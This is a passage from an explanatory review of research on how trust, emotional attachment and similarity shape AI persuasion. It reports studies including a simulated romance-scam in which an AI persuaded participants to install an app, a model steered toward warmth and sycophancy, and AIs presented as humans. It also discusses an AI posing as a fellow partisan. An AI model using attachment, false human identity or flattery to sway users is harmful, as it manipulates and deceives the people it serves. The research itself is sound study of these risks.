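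A helpful record made the AI much more persuasive but had little effect for the human advisers. At the end, the helpful AI persuaded 35 percentage points more people than the AI with a mixed record. The same gap for humans was 6 points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because the humans gave worse explanations. They had no special knowledge, and the researchers told them which answer to defend whether or not they believed it. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Listeners who notice that an adviser was right for a bad reason have little cause to trust the next explanation.

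So the experiment does not show that track records matter less for human advisers than for AI advisers. Other judge–adviser studies have found that people rely more on human advisers who have proved accurate, and a doctor or a knowledgeable friend can usually explain why they were right. Participants were also unlikely to be responding simply to an adviser being human, because the researchers did not tell them whether it was, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

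### Is trust gained or only lost?

From these results, Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Several findings support this. In the second experiment, people who never learned whether the assistant was right followed it about 89% of the time. A perfect record could therefore add little, and people who saw one in the first experiment followed the assistant 95% of the time. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, counting the helpful and mixed groups together. After a helpful record, it persuaded 90% in the last conversation, a rise that could be chance.

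This is compatible with the 35-point advantage of a helpful record in the same experiment, because the 35 points are the gap between the helpful AI and the mixed one. Only part of that gap is a gain from the helpful AI being right. The rest arose because people who saw the mixed AI make mistakes became less willing to follow it.

The sizes of the gain and the loss depend on the starting point, and the 83% is a poor one. In most of those first conversations the AI argued for a true answer, which is easier, while in the last conversation it was right only half the time. A fairer starting point is the first conversation with the mixed AI, which was also right half the time and persuaded 74%. From there the helpful AI rose by 16 points and the mixed AI fell by 19, so the gain and the loss are about equal. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the overall difference. The gain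 is statistically significant in this comparison, but narrowly misses significance when the researchers use every first conversation and adjust for whether the AI was right.

The third experiment also separates gains in trust from losses, because it randomly assigned people to see the correct answers or not. Among people with a helpful assistant, 67% of those who saw the answers followed it, compared with 38% of those who did not. Among people with an unhelpful assistant, 21% of those who saw the answers followed it, compared with 48% of those who did not. In this comparison, seeing a good record raised the share who followed the assistant by 29 percentage points, and seeing a bad one lowered it by 27. Each group had only about 50 people, but differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

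The feedback also showed participants that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong, which may have made them more likely to defer to any adviser. If so, the 29 points overstate the effect of the good record and the 27 points understate the effect of the bad one. Even allowing for that, "lost rather than gained" describes the first two experiments better than the third. A good record had almost no room to help when people were unsure, because nearly all of them followed the AI anyway, but it had plenty when they were sure of their own answer. Political opinions may be more like the cases where people were sure, since the AI in most one-shot experiments leaves the majority of people roughly where they started.

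### Does trust grow over weeks?

Jones and colleagues held all five conversations in one session. Two longer studies followed people for several weeks, but their evidence about cause and effect is much weaker.

In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) invited people in the Netherlands to ask a text-based virtual assistant for a recipe on each of 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a drink from Belvoir, a lesser-known lemonade brand. The 242 people in the final sample then rated the assistant and the brand on seven-point scales. Average trust barely changed, from 4.76 to 4.74 to 4.81, even though the assistant tailored its recipes more closely over time. Liking for the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, trust also rose only slightly over four weeks.

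To see whether trust led to persuasion, Ischen and colleagues compared each person with their own average. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. This comparison rules out lasting differences between people, such as some being more trusting in general, but not things that change from week to week. For example, someone who enjoyed the second week's recipes might have warmed to both the assistant and its lemonade. The pattern did not appear between days 5 and 10, and trust did not predict later intentions to buy the drink at all.

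The study had no control group and everyone used the same assistant, so the brand's growing popularity may only mean that people had by then seen its name three times. Almost everyone completed almost every conversation, so the amount of use varied too little to test well whether more use builds trust. Participants also got little feedback on the recipes, because they could only find out whether one was good by cooking it, which the study did not require.

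The second study covered subjects closer to politics. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models, assigned at random. Each participant discussed a single topic throughout, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They filled in a questionnaire about their trust in language models before each conversation, and afterwards reported how convincing they still found their original arguments and how far the AI had changed their views.

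Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that most people's ratings changed little from one week to the next, typically by about 10 points out of 100. People who trusted language models more said the AI had changed their opinions more, and trust was among the best predictors of this self-reported change.

People rated their trust before the conversation, so being persuaded in it could not have raised those ratings. This helps a little in judging whether trust makes people easier to persuade, but the researchers did not vary trust. People who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them persuadable, or may just be more willing to credit an AI with changing their minds. The study had no group that skipped the conversations, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered remained in the final data. If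 those who disliked the AI were more likely to drop out, the final data would exclude many of the people whose trust fell. The study's design therefore does not justify the word "only" in the paper's title. The questionnaire also asked about language models in general, so the answers reveal little about what participants had learned from the particular assistant they were using.

### When a record changes the effect of a first meeting

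A test with strangers already includes the trust that people bring to an AI they have never used. A track record will change the result only if the assistant is better or worse than they expected and they can notice the difference.

The best-supported finding is that an assistant becomes less persuasive after people see it make mistakes. But the assistant with a mixed record in these experiments was wrong half the time, which was no better than chance. Most people who use a current assistant for everyday tasks will see it make mistakes much less often, so the loss of persuasion in ordinary use is probably smaller than Jones and colleagues measured.

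A track record can make an assistant more persuasive when people see that it was right and would otherwise have kept their own view. The third experiment supports this, and the fourth supports it more weakly. If people would have followed the assistant anyway, or cannot tell whether it was right, the best estimate is that it stays about as persuasive as it was at the first meeting. That last result comes from a few minutes of use, though, and months of habit could change it.

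People notice only some of an assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, as its user expects, but the user catches only half of its mistakes and takes the rest for correct answers. It will appear to be right 90% of the time, so the user's trust could rise even though the assistant is no better than expected. A persuasive assistant might gain more trust this way than an unpersuasive one, because users might miss more of its mistakes.

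It is also unclear how much a track record on one subject affects trust on another. Jones and colleagues showed that four answers about physics or logic affect how people respond to a fifth, but all the questions were of the same general kind and had a correct answer. None of these studies gave people an assistant with a good or bad record on practical questions and then measured its influence on a political opinion. Someone whose assistant was right about their boiler may also trust it about a congestion charge, or may trust it only about boilers.

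## Closeness and attachment built over weeks

A person can grow close to an assistant without learning how often it is right. Someone going through a divorce might talk to one every evening for a month, tell it things they have told nobody else, and start to look forward to the conversations. If the assistant then argues for a congestion charge, they might be more willing to agree, although they have learned nothing about how well it understands transport policy.

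This explanation assumes that repeated contact produces closeness and that closeness makes people easier to persuade. Experiments support the first claim fairly well, but the second is still mostly an assumption.

### Why closeness might persuade

In 1956, Horton and Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" to describe how audiences relate to television and radio personalities who don't know them. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *How AI Companionship Develops* that people often find these one-sided relationships meaningful and intimate. A viewer might feel they know a newsreader they have watched every evening for years. Unlike the newsreader, an AI can respond to the user, ask about their day and refer back to their answer a week later, so the relationship looks much more mutual from the user's side.

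People who grow close to an AI could become easier to persuade because of what they tell it. Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, holds that people form bonds by telling each other about more subjects and in more intimate detail. A persuader could also use those details to choose arguments that will matter to someone. Personalisation barely helped in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those models knew much less about people than a model would after people had confided in it for a month.

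Feeling understood could make people easier to persuade even when the arguments aren't tailored to them. Someone who thinks the other side has understood their objection to a congestion charge, for example, has less reason to keep repeating it and may start to consider the reply.

People may also give way to a friend because they dislike disagreeing or want the relationship to continue. They might say they agree, or do a small favour, without changing their minds. An anonymous rating on a 0–100 scale would miss this effect, but a request to sign a petition might detect it. It is unclear how far people feel the same reluctance with an AI, which will not act hurt if they refuse.

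Closeness could also make people harder to persuade. Many people feel safer contradicting a close friend than a stranger. Someone who likes an assistant because it takes their side may like it less when it argues against them.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on attachment. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. Adding it made the model more likely to joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 to +1, with the unaltered model at 0. This method gave them finer control than written instructions,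 and in simulated conversations the model kept its manner even when the user asked it to change.

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, with a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

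Each Friday, participants in the four-week experiment rated several statements from 0 to 100. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | What participants rated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Whether they felt connected to the AI, and that it understood them and was aware of their thoughts or feelings | +10.3 |
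| Separation distress | Whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | Whether they wished they could talk to it between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice | +2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

Random assignment makes it safe to attribute these differences to the model's behaviour. The subject of the conversations affected reliance and self-disclosure more than the model's behaviour did. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points and self-disclosure by 6.7, and both gaps widened over the month. Although people clearly noticed the model's memory, it made little difference to attachment.

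Some signs of attachment grew over the month while others faded. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People also enjoyed those versions less over time, finding them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less.

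Given these trends, the relationship's effect on persuasion might be largest in the first week and then shrink if people give way because they feel understood. It might instead grow if they give way because they don't want to lose the AI.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model, at a strength of +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of about +0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore not be far below the level that produces the most attachment. An evaluation that compared only a very cold assistant with a very warm one could miss the peak between them.

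At the end of the four-week experiment, 44% of participants stayed to say goodbye to their AI when they could have left at once for the same pay. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the single-session experiment, which suggests that repeated contact mattered. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, and people who complete a month of daily sessions may be more conscientious about goodbyes.

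### How quickly people feel close

The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues seems to conflict with the fall in perceived understanding. Its participants felt closer to the AI each day, by about 0.15 points a session, with an average of 4.2. They also reported deeper and more intimate conversations. But Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement on the fifth day, when the Akbulut study ended. Both findings could be right if closeness rises for a few days and then declines. The conversation topics also differed, since everyone in the five-day study was asking for relationship advice.

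Fifteen minutes may be enough to create some closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany exchange written answers to a series of questions with a partner of the same gender. In the "deep-talk" version, the questions covered subjects such as their most treasured memory. Participants thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance. Half came from real students and half from PaLM 2, an early Google model, which generated six fictional students and their answers.

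Participants then chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner. After deep talk with a partner they believed was human, their average closeness was 4.48 if the partner was actually an AI and 3.85 if it was a human. After small talk, closeness did not detectably differ. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more such words. That may explain the AI's advantage, but the study used only six AI and six human sets of deep-talk answers, which could also have differed in other ways.

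None of the partners had read anything the participant wrote. If people can feel closer to someone whose answers were fixed in advance, at least some closeness comes from having a stranger confide in them and does not require that the stranger understand them.

Other participants had the same deep-talk exchanges but believed their partner was an AI. They wrote shorter answers and felt less close, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human. But their closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange, only slightly less than in the other group. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is stronger than the evidence, because the difference in the AI's advantage between the two labels was not statistically significant.

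The label matters for persuasion tests that do not tell participants whether they are talking to an AI. Some participants will assume they are talking to a person, and may feel closer to it than they would if they knew it was an AI.

### Carrying closeness over to a new chatbot

People who already have an AI companion may not treat a new chatbot as a complete stranger. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai about their own companions. They then invited some of these users to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 remained by the fourth.

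People who felt more attached to their own companion tended to feel more attached to the new chatbot. On a seven-point scale, average attachment to the new chatbot was 0.30 points lower than to their own companion in the first week. The gap widened to 0.79 in the second week, then narrowed to 0.37 and later 0.24. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as people carrying over their existing feelings, losing some of them, and then developing a similar relationship with the new chatbot.

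The evidence for the last step is weak. On a standard scale of parasocial interaction, the gap was 0.56 points in the first week and 0.64 in the fourth, so people recovered from the second week's dip but got no closer than they were at the start. People who disliked the chatbot may also have been more likely to drop out, which would raise the later averages. A simpler possible explanation for the carry-over is that some people rate every chatbot highly.

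If the carry-over is real, one-shot evaluations already include some of the closeness participants have built with other AIs, and the amount would depend on who takes part. In a survey before their experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly. A test with regular companion users might therefore give a different result from one with the general public, even if neither group had used the chatbot before.

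### Attachment is not persuasion

Someone can miss an assistant when it is gone and still reject its view of the congestion charge. To show that closeness persuades, a study has to measure both how close people feel and how much they change their minds or do what the AI asks.

Kirk and colleagues collected data that let them test whether relationship-seeking models were more persuasive and whether the difference grew over the month. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and afterwards. Participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. But the paper reports only the results on enjoyment, attachment, wellbeing and how people thought about AI, and leaves the results on influence to a separate manuscript.

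The paper does report one change of belief after four weeks. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. This may have little to do with closeness, because a model that expresses emotions and claims to have experiences offers apparent evidence of consciousness, which someone could find convincing without feeling attached to the model.

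The effect of a single session on this belief was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations are needed. However, they measured the belief a month after the single session but immediately after the last conversation in the four-week experiment. A single session might have had an effect that faded during the month.

### Warmth and over-reliance

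Akbulut and colleagues tested a form of compliance after the fifth session. Participants proposed new uses for a household item, believing part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People whose AI had used memories or survey answers to personalise its replies accepted about as many impossible suggestions as people whose AI had no information about them.

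This result is weak evidence about closeness, because personalisation had not made people feel any closer to the AI. The groups could have accepted the same number of bad suggestions even if closeness does make people less critical. The group with the memory-based AI did accept more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average. That difference could well be due to chance, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and the study included many others.

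Participants also said they were more willing to take the AI's advice as the days went by. Over the same period, they came to feel closer to it and to see it as more competent and useful. The study cannot show which of these changes, if any, made them more receptive.

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues did measure persuasion, but it varied only the assistant's manner. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a neutral, plain assistant, adding warmth reduced the assistant's effect by about 7 points, and so did adding references to the participant's background. Adding both reduced it by 3.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The 7-point reductions may be overestimates because they are smaller than the effects the study was designed to detect reliably. When a study can't reliably detect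 an effect, statistically significant estimates of it tend to be too large.

The additions might have reduced persuasion by making the assistant seem less competent or more obviously intent on persuading. The personal references also made answers about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget, and irrelevant material can make relevant material less persuasive. None of these explanations is a reason to expect that a month of friendly conversation would also reduce persuasion.

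Yazan and colleagues also distinguished emotional trust from trust in the assistant's competence. Among people who rated its competence equally, each additional point of emotional trust on a seven-point scale was associated with moving about 3 points less far from the experts. Each additional point of trust in its competence was associated with moving about 3.5 points further. These are only correlations, but they do not suggest that feeling close to an assistant is enough to change minds.

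*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found the opposite correlation. People who rated their closeness to a fundraising chatbot one point higher gave its charity an average of €1.00 more. Closeness may have made them more generous, or people who were already inclined to give may have felt closer to a chatbot that was raising money. In support of the second explanation, people who viewed charitable giving one point more favourably gave an average of €0.73 more.

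### A request after a week of conversation

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether people would comply with a partner's request after a week of contact. The researchers simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam, but limited it to friendly text conversations. For seven days, each of 22 participants talked to a person trained for the study and to an AI, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

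Of the 22 people, these percentages correspond to about ten who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. The same people received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, it would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The AI's compliance rate is itself very uncertain, since a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to about two-thirds.

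The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may just have found one app more useful. Participants also sent the AI 70–80% of their messages. They may have trusted it more because it was better company, or because they talked to it more.

The study's main weakness on closeness is that nobody received the request from a stranger. It compares two relationships of the same length, so it cannot show how much either one added. The week of conversation added only about 6 percentage points if 40% of people would have installed the productivity app for someone they had just met, but about 41 if 5% would have.

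Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust through behaviour. After exchanging answers, participants played a game in which they could risk money by trusting their partner. But 47% handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the analysis.

In a study by Velez and colleagues, participants used a chatbot for twelve weeks and then had an openly persuasive chat with it, which changed many people's views. But no newcomers had the same chat for comparison, so it is unclear whether the twelve weeks made it more persuasive, less persuasive or neither.

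### How much closeness would have to add

In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking behaviour raised perceived understanding by about 10 points. If that increase alone produced the relational effect of 3 percentage points in the congestion-charge example, each point would have to add 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. None of these studies provides an experimental estimate of this per-point effect, and it could be zero or negative.

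Making a model warmer would not be enough to estimate how attachment affects persuasion, because the model's other behaviour also changes. Kirk and colleagues tested their model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its score rose from 37% when warmth was set to a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though participants experienced slightly less extreme strengths. A model that readily agrees with people is unlikely to be good at changing their minds.

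People may feel closest to the assistants that challenge them least. These assistants could influence users mainly by making them more certain of what they already believe. An evaluation that has the AI argue against each participant's existing view would not detect this effect, however long the participant had been using the AI.

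## Similarity between persuader and persuaded

Similarity can make friends look more persuasive than they are. Suppose a woman and the friend she cycles to work with both support the congestion charge. They could have become friends because they both cycle, and cyclists may like congestion charges anyway, so their agreement doesn't show that one persuaded the other.

Similarity might also affect persuasion directly, if people give more weight to arguments from someone like themselves. An AI could exploit this by presenting itself as a fellow cyclist or Democrat. Researchers have to randomly assign people to similar and dissimilar persuaders to test this effect, because records of who agrees with whom don't separate similarity's two roles.

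### How similarity imitates influence

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 cyclists and 1,000 drivers, each person has one close friend from their own group, and nobody influences anybody. Sixty percent of the cyclists and twenty percent of the drivers sign a petition for the congestion charge.

| | Cyclists | Drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose friend signed | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Those among them who signed | 360 | 40 | 400 (50%) |
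| People whose friend did not sign | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Those among them who signed | 240 | 160 | 400 (33%) |

People whose friend signed are 17 percentage points more likely to sign than everyone else, although no one has persuaded anyone. The gap arises because people whose friend signed are more likely to be cyclists: 75% of them are, compared with 33% of the rest. Among cyclists, 60% sign whether or not their friend did. A researcher who knew who cycled could remove the gap by comparing cyclists only with each other, but without that information might report it as influence.

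*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) measured the size of this error in a real network of 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messaging service. Yahoo launched a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in July 2007. Five months later, the share of a person's contacts who used Yahoo! Go was five times as high for its users as for non-users.

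The researchers had 46 pieces of information about each person and their network, including demographics, location, type of phone and which kinds of web page they read. From these they estimated how likely each person was to have a friend who used Yahoo! Go. They then paired each person who had such a friend with someone who was equally likely to have one but didn't, and compared how often people in the two groups took up the service.

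In the first two weeks, people with at least one friend on the service were nine times as likely to adopt it as people chosen at random, but only about three times as likely as their matched partners. For people with four or more such friends, the comparison with random people gave an estimate of influence seven times as large as the comparison with matched partners. Over the whole period, similarity accounted for just over half of the adoptions that seemed to have spread from friend to friend. Aral and colleagues treat the rest as an upper limit on influence, because friends may also have been alike in ways that Yahoo did not record.

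### Why better statistics may not help

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that this limit applies to such data in general. They treat homophily as well established, citing a 2001 review by the sociologists McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, and ask what can be learned despite it.

Their example is a parent asking Ian, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might say yes because Joey would inspire him. But they might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it might also lead each of them to jump. Or they might both be standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Holding Joey back would help to stop Ian only if Joey influences him.

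The proof concerns an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for thrills, that affects both who becomes friends and what they do. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence that Ian does, so it helps to predict whether Ian will jump later, even if Joey has no influence on him. Even if researchers know that Joey jumped first and allow for what Ian did in the past, the same data are compatible with different amounts of influence. To determine the amount, they need to record the traits that drive either the friendship or the behaviour, or make strong assumptions that they cannot test with the data.

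Connected people may also hold the same view because they share the same surroundings, a separate problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. Two neighbours may both support a congestion charge because they live on the same noisy road, even if they have nothing else in common.

Shalizi and Thomas also show that the opposite error is possible. If cyclists are no keener on the charge than drivers, but the petition happens to start with a cyclist and passes from friend to friend, cyclists will be more likely to sign. An analyst who ignored the friendships would then attribute the difference to cycling rather than to influence.

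Very detailed data can sometimes bring estimates made without an experiment close to the right answer. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) tested such estimates against a large randomised experiment on how information spreads on Facebook. A simple comparison overstated friends' influence by 320%. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics barely helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, and adding thousands of other behaviours raised this to over 97%.

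An AI company has similarly rich records of its users and could compare long-standing users with new ones. The comparison would be biased because people stay with assistants whose opinions already suit them. Adjusting for what users said in their first weeks could remove much of this bias, but the company could not tell how much was left unless it also ran an experiment.

### Do people listen more to someone like themselves?

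The most striking experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) reports an experiment that recruited more than 1,300 black men in Oakland, California, mostly at barbershops, and offered them a free health check. About half came to the clinic, where the researchers randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, some black and some not. The men first saw a photo of their doctor on a tablet and chose which tests they wanted. They could change their choices after meeting him.

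Men assigned to black doctors chose about as many tests as the others when they had seen only a photo of their doctor. After meeting the doctor, they were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to accept preventive services. The gap was larger for tests that needed a blood sample, at 20 points for diabetes and 26 for cholesterol.

The photo had no effect, which suggests that similarity did not work as a simple cue. Alsan and colleagues think better communication is the likelier explanation for why a shared background helped, partly because the men were more likely to talk about their health problems with black doctors.

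Although researchers can assign patients to doctors, they cannot assign a doctor's race. With only 14 doctors in the study, the black doctors may have differed from the others in some way besides race. Alsan and colleagues found that the two groups were alike in age, experience and medical school ranking, and that patients rated them equally highly. The result also held when they removed the most successful black doctor and the least successful of the others. But the black doctors saw black male patients more often in their usual work, so practice with these patients could partly explain the result.

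Similarity seems to matter much less in conversations about opinions. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* combined eight experiments in which people talked directly with a persuader. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whether or not the two people shared a race, gender, age group, or any combination of these. The Oakland result may therefore depend on its setting. Alsan and colleagues cite evidence that black American men distrust medicine more than other groups do, partly because of past abuse by health authorities. Agreeing to a blood test also takes more trust than changing an answer on a survey.

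There is also little sign that the source of a political advertisement matters. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Advertisements from the candidates' own campaigns and from outside groups had about the same effect.

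Some evidence suggested that a shared party made advertisements more persuasive, but only among Democrats. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats by 0.11 points in the intended direction, while pro-Republican ones had no detectable effect on them. Republicans responded about equally to both.

These results rule out large absolute differences more convincingly than proportional ones. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.07 points on a five-point scale, which is tiny but larger than the average effect. If a similar source doubled the effect of an advertisement, it would add only 0.05 points, which few studies could detect. Doubling the effect of a conversation that moves people 10 points out of 100 would be easy to detect. The senders in these experiments were also organisations, none of which resembled a viewer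 as a neighbour might.

### Giving a chatbot an identity

A single sentence of instructions can give a chatbot a group identity. In some of the experiments in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the researchers told a model that it was an American consumer "who identifies as a democrat", or a Republican, and that it should talk as normal people do. Talking to a bot from the party they opposed made participants feel less hostile towards that party. These experiments deliberately paired people with a bot unlike them, so the result doesn't show whether a similar bot would be better at arguing for a policy.

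*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 403 US adults talked to a new chatbot that was supposedly either American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"). Both were really GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's view of government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, people who expected the Chinese chatbot rated it 0.26 SD lower on honesty and good intentions than the other group rated the American one, but just as competent. The two chatbots still changed opinions by similar amounts. Across both groups, people moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the AI's side.

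The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.28 SD between the two labels, but not smaller differences that would matter in an evaluation. The relational effect in the congestion-charge example, for instance, was 0.12 SD.

Party identity affected persuasion in an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 US participants, who each held a belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control makes housing more affordable. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

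Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest one. A warning about bias in no particular direction reduced the AI's persuasive effect less than either partisan warning did, so people were responding to which side the AI seemed to favor.

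This does not contradict the findings on nationality. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 SD, and Liu and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size. The warning also gave people a reason to expect slanted arguments about the economy. Knowing that a Chinese company made a chatbot, by contrast, reveals little about whether social media makes people stupid.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that an AI loses influence when people think it favours the opposing party. It doesn't show whether an AI gains influence when people think it favours their own, because no participants were told that ChatGPT did. Most people in the group that received no warning had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, so telling them it favoured their party may have made it more persuasive. An evaluation could test this by giving the same arguments to a chatbot with a matching persona, one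 with an opposing persona and one with none. The matching persona might also backfire, as references to participants' own work and hobbies did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

### Does it matter whether people think they are talking to a person?

The most basic trait a persuader can share with someone is being human. Researchers can easily test how much this matters by having the same AI talk to everyone and varying only whether they describe it as a human or an AI. Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt closer to a partner they believed was human, so one might expect them to be easier to persuade too.

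Most experiments have found that labelling a persuader as human or AI makes little or no difference. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot identify itself as either a human or an AI, the average effects on attitudes to immigration were identical straight afterwards and almost identical five weeks later. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages instead of having a conversation. Messages with a human label had an effect about 1 point larger than those with an AI label, which could easily be chance. The difference rose to 1.8 points, close to statistical significance, when people who did not believe the label were excluded.

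Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tried the same thing on beliefs that people are thought to hold stubbornly. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and in the other beliefs by about 5. Describing the chatbot as an "expert" rather than an AI made no detectable difference. However, the "expert" label only implied a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly thought it was a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

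Two more recent sets of experiments did find a difference, but in opposite directions. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies with S. Jung in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants resisted less because they saw little point in arguing with an AI. He gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

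By contrast, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI persuaded people more when they thought it was human. The participants had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4, presented as either an AI or a person such as a journalist or a trainee social worker, argued against the theory. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human.

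Part of that gap may arise because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and kept about 180 who believed it. People who fall for a deception may also be easier to persuade. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have cut the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 1.7. If they had moved as far as the people with the AI label, the advantage would have been about 4 points. So the exclusions probably exaggerate the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it.

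Ballot and colleagues did not find that people argued less with the AI. Participants considered it less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The topic could explain why the results differ from Tomaino's. Few people suspect a chatbot of having an agenda about morning exercise, but people who distrust vaccines might well suspect a chatbot that defends vaccines. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that the public has become warier of AI since Boissin and colleagues collected their data, though neither study can test this.

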